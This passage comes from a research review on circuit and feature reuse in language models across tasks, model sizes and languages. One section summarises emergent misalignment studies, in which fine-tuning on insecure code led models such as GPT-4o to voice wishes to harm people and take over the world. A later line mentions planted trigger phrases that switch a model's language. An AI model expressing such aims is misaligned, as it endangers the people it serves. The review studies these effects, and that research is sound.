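Most of a task's prompts depend on the same attention heads and MLP blocks, but other tasks depend on them too. Removing the addition circuit harms addition barely more than removing the circuit for science questions does. Removing a task's own neurons, however, harms it much more than removing another task's neurons does, though few neurons matter for most of the task's prompts. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The difference in harm between removing a task's own parts and removing another task's was then 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

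The 56% figure is probably too high. Most EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of a model's MLP blocks, so a random set chosen from the remaining components cannot contain as many of them. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits with each other.

Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani also built stricter circuits, using only the components that mattered for every prompt, and removed only those that a pair of tasks did not share. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more.

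### Circuits made of SAE features

If neurons are inconsistent because each one represents several features, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer. Average reuse across inputs was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons in the same model. For components, reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons.

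Latents were about as task-specific as neurons. The gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for latents, 29.7% for neurons and roughly zero for components. Latents described circuits more compactly, with a typical circuit needing 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. However, the latent circuits were not both specific to a task and consistent across its prompts. Dictionaries four times larger did not increase reuse.

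The name task suggests why. Removing the 256 latents that were important for at least half of its prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important latents for each prompt made the model far less likely to give the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The model might apply the same procedure to "Mary" and "Susan" through different latents. Low reuse of latents or neurons across inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general method.

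### What overlap can mean

High overlap between components is also ambiguous, because two tasks may share an algorithm or only need the same basic processing. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the method tends to select MLP blocks, which are large and few. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of these blocks, and its circuits consist almost entirely of them. Two random selections of 22 blocks from the 26 would overlap by about 0.73.

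The circuits' sizes and shared parts imply an average overlap of roughly 0.8 in the two Gemma models, only slightly above chance. In the Llama and Qwen models, average overlap was about 0.35 to 0.43, around twice the chance level for sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Unrelated tasks in these models do share more parts than expected by chance, but this sharing is much smaller than the raw average suggests.

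In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If each circuit contained the same number of MLP blocks chosen at random, about three would appear in all six. The other three components were attention heads. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which often means a head is doing little. Another sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, especially digits in addition and names in the name task. This second head may collect relevant information whatever the task, which would make it a reusable part. The researchers did not investigate what the MLP blocks do.

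The choice of attribution method affects the circuit found even more than the choice of task. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits overlapped by only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks under EAP-IG. Some of this difference comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks. Even so, someone comparing an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for Boolean logic could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

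Low overlap can also mislead, because circuits that share few connections may still perform the same computation. In their copying task, Makou and colleagues varied how common the copied words were in the model's training data. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the researchers found no reliable sign of different computations when they tested each circuit on the other words. In every Pythia model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. The same tests could find differences, since they detected separate mechanisms in small models trained to follow two different rules.

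Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, because the search keeps only one of several equivalent routes. Many studies use tests that hide the problem, because they keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just those the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

But circuits that look different sometimes do behave differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the top 5% of connections for variants of the same task. In one case, two circuits overlapped by 0.46, but the first variant's circuit reproduced only 39% of the model's behaviour on the second variant, while the second variant's own circuit reproduced 93%. Circuits that overlap by around 0.5 may therefore be interchangeable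 or not, and testing each circuit on the other task is more informative than measuring their overlap.

### Consistency, generalisation and training

Li and Subramani suggest that the low specificity in their results may arise because training encourages models to develop general components that support many behaviours. These components could be what allows a model to generalise. For example, a model may be able to learn from examples in a prompt because it can apply the same retrieval steps to new material. Low specificity is still a problem for researchers who want to edit one ability without affecting others, but if this explanation is correct, the components that many tasks share are worth studying in their own right.

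A related idea is that a model that uses the same circuit on every version of a task should generalise better. Sun (2025) tested this in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. The method scores every connection by how much removing it changes performance, instead of dividing parts into those inside and outside a circuit. Stability is the average rank correlation between these scores for different versions of a task, and it equals 1 if the connections always rank in the same order.

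Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on 64 versions of addition, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. When the threshold for a match was a correlation of 0.4, all 64 belonged to one connected group, which suggests some common machinery. At 0.6 they split into about five groups, including one for problems where the first number was longer and another for problems where the second was longer. A model that fully used the fact that a + b = b + a would not need to separate these. The model's accuracy also depended on the order. It was 70% when adding a two-digit number to a six-digit one and 47% with the numbers the other way round.

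Whether stability is desirable depends on what the versions of a task should have in common. Adding brackets to an expression such as "not not True" should make no difference, but the small model phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when they were added. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so using different circuits is reasonable.

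Sun also found that asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step increased both stability and accuracy on questions about sports. In that experiment the versions were random samples of the same questions, so the result partly measures how much the circuit estimates vary by chance. The case studies show that stability and generalisation can go together, but not that stability causes generalisation. They also compare versions of one task, so they are better evidence about reuse across inputs than across tasks.

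Li and Subramani found that OLMo-2-1B's circuits became less consistent across inputs during training. The opposite might be expected if capable models rely on more consistent circuits. They examined the model at ten points in a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. For this test, a task's circuit included only components that mattered for at least 95% of its prompts. Reuse across inputs was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when it ranged from 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training phase, it was between 19% and 26% on the name task and at most 19% on the others.

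The model's size was fixed, so parameter count cannot explain this decline. The model may have begun with a few generic processes and later learned to treat different prompts differently. But on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, its accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run, so the early "circuits" may only show how it guessed. Final training on selected data raised reuse to at least 30% on the questions about colours, where accuracy jumped from 38% to 98%, but lowered it to 7% on the name task.

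### Does overlap change with model size?

No published study appears to measure how circuit overlap between unrelated tasks changes across several sizes of one model family. Li and Subramani studied models from three families, so differences between the models could come from architecture or training rather than size.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examined two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on five judging tasks, such as rating a sentence's grammar or the quality of a chatbot's answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 27B also used largely the same components across tasks, but the connections between those components overlapped less than in Qwen2.5-7B.

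Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In larger models, the most important connections also varied between samples of the same task, as would happen if several routes worked equally well. Part of the difference also has a simpler explanation. They compared circuits of a fixed size, such as the top 200 connections, and circuits of the same size share fewer connections by chance in a larger model.

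They also identified a common core for judging by finding the components that mattered both for giving a rating and for answering yes or no. When merged across three of the tasks, this core had ten components in Qwen2.5-7B and two in Qwen2.5-14B, and seven in Gemma 3 12B and three in Gemma 3 27B. Removing it from Gemma 3 12B cut accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge from 79% to 18%, while removing random components of the same kinds cut it to 56%. Removing the core from Gemma 3 27B did not reduce accuracy on these questions.

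The larger Gemma model might therefore keep judging more separate from knowledge, but the test removed too little of that model to reveal much sharing between the two abilities. It removed three components from the larger model and seven from the smaller one, and removing three random components from the larger model did no harm either.

*Weight Patching* (2026) covers more varied instructions and reports that the most important attention heads and neurons mostly differed between six kinds of instruction in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the models follow a common procedure but carry it out with different parts. The three models belong to different generations of Llama, so changes in design and training could hide a real effect of size. The comparison also leaves out whole MLP blocks, which made up most of the common core in Li and Subramani's study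 of Llama 3.2 3B.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) covers a better range of model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in Qwen3, but it compares the same operations in two different memory systems. The 30 most important features for retrieving information in each system overlapped by 0.28 to 0.30 in the smaller models and by 0.22 in the largest. This small fall is hard to interpret because the number of features was fixed at 30.

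Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are consistent within a task and distinct from those of other tasks. That would mean less reuse across tasks, whereas Merullo and colleagues' suggestion about deeper models would mean more reuse. To test these ideas, researchers would need to study the same unrelated tasks in several sizes of one model family, using circuits that make up the same fraction of each model, and run a specificity test as well as compute an overlap score.

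## Whether findings from one task carry over to others

Two circuits can share many parts without those parts doing the same job in both. So a more direct test of reuse is to take something found on one task, such as a group of attention heads or a direction in the model's activations, and try it on another. If mechanisms become more general as models grow, findings should carry over more often in larger models.

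### Vectors that stand for a task

A language model can work out a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", it should continue with "dry". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head, averaged the results over their tasks and kept roughly the top 2% of heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on it:

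function vector = Σ (head's average output on the task), over the selected heads

The heads are the same for every task, but the vectors differ. To test a vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, using a prompt with no examples.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without the vector, six tasks | With the vector, six tasks | With the vector, 34 other tasks |
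|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | not reported |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 74.2% |

The vectors also worked in other contexts. In GPT-J, adding the vector for opposites to ordinary sentences that began by asking what a word means raised the share of correct answers from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a vector late in the network had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than carrying it out.

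These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples. They therefore measure how much of a model's ability the vector reproduces, which removes some of a stronger model's advantage. But the comparison covers only three models, from different families. GPT-NeoX is three times the size of GPT-J and did no better. Llama 2 did better, but it was trained on at least four times as much text as either, so the extra training could explain its result.

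### Which heads matter in larger models

Todd and colleagues chose heads by their average effect over all the tasks, so their selection doesn't show whether heads chosen on some tasks matter on others. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored heads on 26 tasks, then removed them while testing the models on 19 other tasks. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

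Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had argued that induction heads may be behind most in-context learning, though its evidence was strongest for small models without MLP blocks. Many heads score fairly high on both measures, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind, they kept the top 2% of the other. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

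So the same heads matter for tasks that weren't used to select them, although four of the 19 tasks were variations on ones in the original collection. The trend with size is less clear. The gap between the two kinds of head widened in larger models, perhaps partly because these models have more accuracy to lose. But that would not explain why removing induction heads became no more harmful than removing random heads, so the balance between the two mechanisms probably shifted.

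However, function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size. They were highest in Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the number of dimensions in each head may affect the scores. A model can also depend more on function-vector heads without each head serving more tasks.

Attention heads changed during training even when model size stayed fixed. In Pythia, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction.

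*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested function vectors on newer models, Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. It reports that the vectors could not make the Gemma 3 models do a task without examples. The extraction method may be at fault, but the result means that success with larger models is not yet a general rule.

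### Directions that separate true from false

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If a model has one general feature for truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the model simple true and false statements and recorded its activations at the full stop, where activation patching had shown an effect on the model's verdict. They then computed

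truth direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

A new statement is classified as true if its activation points far enough along a direction found using one dataset. The transfer test applies that direction, unchanged, to a dataset with a different topic or grammar.

A direction can separate true statements from false ones in one dataset without representing truth. For example, a probe that detected how closely two names are associated would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but it would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true, because the names are just as closely associated there.

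Larger models seemed less prone to this problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the largest model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark concluded from these three sizes that models represent more abstract concepts as they grow. One of them added, in a comment on the online post *how well do truth probes generalise*, that probes also seemed to transfer better in larger models, a conclusion based on the same three sizes.

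In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared their transfer scores with those of a classifier that used only the statements' wording. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
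| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence of a shared feature, because wording alone gives no help. But the 13-billion-parameter model already does almost perfectly, so a larger model has little room to improve. In the other two rows, the larger model did much worse on one test and better on the other, though its better score, 0.55, is barely above guessing. The probe no longer gave the wrong answer almost every time, as it had with the smaller model, but it had not learned to recognise truth in "smaller than" statements. The choice of training data made more difference than the choice of model.

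### Do truth probes transfer better in larger models?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent trend. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

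| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to capability, which fits the data better than parameter count does. Results for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models differ far more than results for the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models. They tested only two sizes from each generation of Llama. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the table doesn't show how well the probes worked.

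Whether a probe carries over also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on similar statements. But up to layer 10 they ranked almost all false negated statements above true ones, and they worked on both kinds only in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for models of this size. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation still accounted for as much of the difference between true and false statements as one that does not. Some of the apparent advantage of the 70-billion-parameter models could therefore come from the choice of layer.

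Poulis and colleagues also found a limit shared by all four of their models (2 to 9 billion parameters). Probes transferred well between simple facts, negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". They transferred poorly to statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained some information about the answer that the first probe's direction did not capture.

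A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on average on simple facts about cities, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves. If a model cannot do a calculation, it may not represent whether the stated answer is correct, and poor transfer would then reflect its limited ability.

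### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that models have truth directions at every level of generality. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes mostly failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

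A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so one direction covers every case, even though a probe trained on one dataset doesn't find it. That direction may still be a combination of several specialised ones. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, adding most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it. The test used factual questions, which favours directions found on factual data. Still, being able to read a general direction from a model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

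The pattern of transfer was similar in the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types and tested them on sycophantic lies, the probes scored 0.74 on both base models. They scored 0.59 and 0.62 on the chat versions, which had further training, so in this test that training changed transfer more than size did.

Other researchers had taken the angle between probes as evidence against a shared truth feature. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that in three small models, most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions and transfer worked only between similar ones. Ying and colleagues reply that ordinary angles are misleading, because the activations in their data varied mainly in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. For two probes a and b, they instead computed

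similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ records how the test activations vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the same kind of data and is nearly always right, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. But the result does show that two probes can point in almost perpendicular directions and still give much the same answers.

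A related kind of probe predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a Llama model, such a probe kept 81% of its advantage over guessing when applied to new datasets. In Gemma and Qwen models, the probes did worse than guessing on average. This suggests that model family matters, though it doesn't show whether the difference comes from design or training.

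*No Answer Needed* (2025) tested probes that use only the question. Probes trained on trivia questions transferred to several other datasets, but not to arithmetic word problems. Training a good probe took fewer examples for larger models. This suggests that the signal is clearer in larger models, but not that it covers more tasks.

### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is a different kind of test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after further training on insecure code, GPT-4o answered some unrelated questions with statements about wanting to harm people and take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. One explanation is that the model already had a general feature for something like deception or harm, and training strengthened it instead of teaching a separate habit of writing insecure code.

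There is some evidence for this from model internals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activations before and after narrow training and found that the changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts overlapped moderately or highly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a study in which misaligned activations had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with a direction already present in the base model. They also cite a method, based on features people have identified with sparse autoencoders, that cut misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters.

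Much of the overlap between prompts could reflect a change in style rather than a feature for harm. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another analysis in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein's study is the broadest test of model size. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies' scores separates the effect of insecure code from the effect that any further training would have.

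Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, but this came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters and relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger ones tended to be less misaligned, though that trend was not statistically significant.

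Several differences other than size could contribute. Both open models with a consistent effect are mixtures of experts, and the largest Llama model tested had 70 billion parameters. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed about twice the effect of the base version, which is the same size. Models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, even after the researchers controlled for size.

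Training on reckless medical advice gave a stronger correlation with size, 0.90, and made all 12 models tested more misaligned. But this was an easier test, because the evaluation included questions about safety and harm that closely resembled the training material. A loss of truthfulness is better evidence that the effect had spread, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful. The correlation between size and loss of truthfulness was 0.72.

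The timing also complicates the idea of one shared feature. With insecure code, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. If the same feature produced the narrow skill and the misalignment, they should usually have developed together. This happened in two cases, where models became less truthful when they had learned less than 6% of the task. More often, the broad change came only with continued training, so larger models may show more of it partly because they finish learning the narrow task sooner. These experiments measured behaviour, and the internal studies did not follow the proposed feature across a range of model sizes, so it is still unclear whether larger models reuse it more widely.

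## Whether larger models share more features between languages

Translating a sentence changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so comparing languages is a cleaner test of reuse than comparing two tasks, which may not need similar steps. A model with one feature for smallness should activate it on "small", "petit" and "小", while a model with a separate feature for each language should activate mostly different features on the three words. Researchers' most direct claims that reuse increases with scale are also about features shared between languages.

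### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In the cross-layer version, latents from one layer can contribute to the outputs of every later block:

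predicted output of block m = b_m + Σ W_{ℓ→m} z_ℓ, over all layers ℓ up to m

Here z_ℓ lists how active each latent is at layer ℓ, W_{ℓ→m} holds what those latents add to block m's output, and b_m is a constant. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, which Anthropic calls features.

The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of how latents influence one another and the answer, and removed the weakest parts. The three graphs were very similar. Latents for smallness and for opposites led to latents for largeness, while a separate group of latents tracked the language and helped select the right word for "large".

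They then tested each part of this circuit by swapping it for another:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the latents for opposites and activated latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
- **Operand:** They replaced the latents for small size with latents for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
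- **Language:** They replaced the early latents that detect the language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The first two swaps are the stronger evidence of reuse, because latents found in English had the same effect in French and Chinese. However, the synonym swap required activating the latents at six times their normal level, so it shows what the circuit can do under unusual conditions.

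The circuits were also less alike than they look in the diagrams. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A latent can be active but have little effect on the answer, and pruning can also remove one that falls just below the cut-off in one language. These fractions don't estimate how much of the whole model is multilingual, since the researchers had already grouped these 27 latents as multilingual. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

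The multilingual latents for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. The French and Chinese words relied more on extra latents for producing a word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representations are multilingual but that English is the default output.

### Overlap on translated paragraphs

To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They recorded every latent that was active anywhere in each version, then computed the Jaccard overlap between versions at each layer. Because some latents are active on almost any text, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages to measure the overlap expected by chance.

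Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English or French, pairs that have no alphabet in common. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues write that multilingual features make up a larger fraction of a model's representations as scale increases.

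Two models can't establish a trend, and a difference between them could come from training or general ability as well as parameter count. The large gain for Chinese fits an explanation based on ability. English and French share many names, numbers and word pieces, so even a weak model would show some overlap between them. English and Chinese share far fewer, so overlap depends more on whether the model can interpret both versions of a text. If the smaller model was poor at Chinese, it would score low regardless of how it organised what it had learned.

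Dictionary width also affects the comparison. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower latents because of feature splitting, and a narrow latent is less likely to be active in two languages. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had the wider dictionary, this would have lowered its score, and the real difference could be larger than reported. If the smaller model had the wider dictionary, some of the reported difference could be an artefact.

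### Different sizes of the same model

Comparisons within one model family reduce some of these problems. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared three sizes of Gemma 3 using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words. Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of each sentence. The table shows the average overlap across all layers of the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

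| Sentences compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, about 22 latents were active on each text. At that size, an overlap of 0.39 would mean that the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase shared 12 or 13 latents, compared with about five for unrelated sentences. Two random sets of 22 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would almost never share any, so unrelated sentences are a much better baseline than random sets.

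Karne repeated the analysis on the models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The structure was much the same at all three sizes, though the smallest model's results were noisier. In each model, changing only the script mattered less than changing the language, and sentences with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline. Karne plots these results as curves and doesn't give an average for each size, so there could still be a modest trend.

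All three models had dictionaries with 16,384 latents. If a larger model has more features, a dictionary of fixed size may divide them more coarsely, which could raise overlap. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times wider on the largest model, overlap fell at every depth. So even if models have similar scores at a fixed width, overlap could fall with model size if the dictionary grew with the model.

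*Qwen-Scope* compares Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters on one topic, toxic language. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team scored latents by

share of toxic texts on which the latent is active − share of clean texts on which it is active

and kept the ten with the highest scores at each layer. The lists for different languages overlapped somewhat more in the larger model. Its dictionaries were twice as wide, which would be expected to lower overlap, so their width probably doesn't explain the increase. With only ten latents in each list, though, a small change can move the score a lot. Two lists that share five latents score 0.33, and two that share six score 0.43.

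The Qwen Team also used the latents found in English to detect toxic text in the other languages, marking a text as toxic if any chosen latent was active. This worked better in the larger model, and better for Russian and French than for Arabic, Chinese or Amharic. Successful detection in a new language is stronger evidence of shared features than overlap is, because it shows that the latent responds to similar content in that language. However, the larger model may also have done better because it is better at these languages in general.

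In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied planted phrases that make a model switch to French or German. They found latents that detected both phrases well (an F1 score of at least 0.8) in 13 of 27 eligible layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the 10 eligible layers of a 1-billion-parameter model.

### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Research on attention heads shows a less consistent link between model size and sharing across languages. *The Same but Different* (2025), a case study, found evidence of circuits shared between English and Chinese. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to 29 languages in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), using six models from five families. They studied how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in Spanish "yo hablo" (I speak) and "tú hablas" (you speak).

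Each prompt named a verb, asked for its present tense and gave a pronoun. The researchers ran the model with the wrong pronoun, then patched in one attention head's output from a run with the right one. For languages whose verbs change, they scored each head by

recovery = (D_patched − D_wrong) / (D_right − D_wrong)

where D is the logit of the right verb ending minus the logit of the other ending. If D is 4 with the right pronoun, −2 with the wrong one and 1 after patching, the head recovers half of the difference. The scores for all the heads form a map of where agreement happens, and the researchers correlated these maps between languages, ignoring whether each head helped or hurt.

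Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, but it varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Unrelated maps would have an average correlation of zero however many heads a model has, so a larger model doesn't score higher by chance. The maps could still be alike partly because some layers matter for any prompt of this form. To check for this, the researchers used a simpler score that also works for languages such as Chinese and Swedish, whose verbs don't change. On this score, languages whose verbs change were much more like each other than like languages whose verbs don't.

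English is a useful test because its verbs change only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks". When the prompts involved this form, English was more similar to the other languages whose verbs agree with their subjects, in all six models. How much two languages share therefore depends on whether they need the same operation, not only on which languages they are.

Heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair also divided their attention similarly, with an average similarity of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers described each head by only three numbers (its attention to the pronoun, to the verb's dictionary form, and to everything else), and the third was usually the largest.

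Gidi and colleagues tested the effect of size on a smaller set of 16 languages. They used five sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, two sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2. Similarity rose with size in some model families but levelled off or changed little in others. Better accuracy didn't reliably go with more sharing either, and languages and models with similar accuracy could differ noticeably in how much they shared. Further training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on sharing.

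### The effect of training data

If size doesn't determine how much a model shares between languages, the training data might. Models may share features only because English dominates their data and they process everything through English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the English share of the data from 20% to 90% and divided the rest equally between the other four languages. They also trained a model with no English.

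For each latent, they counted the texts in each language on which it was active and converted the counts into shares p. They then computed

multilingual score = −(Σ p ln p) / ln 5

A latent equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0. In the 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end, whatever the English share. This was true even of the model with no English, so shared middle layers don't require a dominant language.

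This score measures how evenly a latent is active across languages, whether or not it represents the same meaning in each. A latent for commas could score close to 1. The researchers also traced individual circuits and found multilingual groups in the middle layers, though circuits for words such as "the" stayed mostly language-specific.

Harrasse and colleagues didn't find this rise and fall in their models with four layers and about 68 million parameters, where every layer had a similar score. They suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size. But the smaller models also had a third as many layers as the larger ones and were trained on simple stories instead of web text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Similar scores across layers also don't mean that the smaller models shared less overall.

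Even in the mixture with 90% English, each other language made up 2.5% of the data, a much larger share than many languages have on the web. Karne's results suggest that sharing is less reliable for rarer languages. He selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had automatically written labels describing content. He then checked whether these latents were active on other versions of the same sentence.

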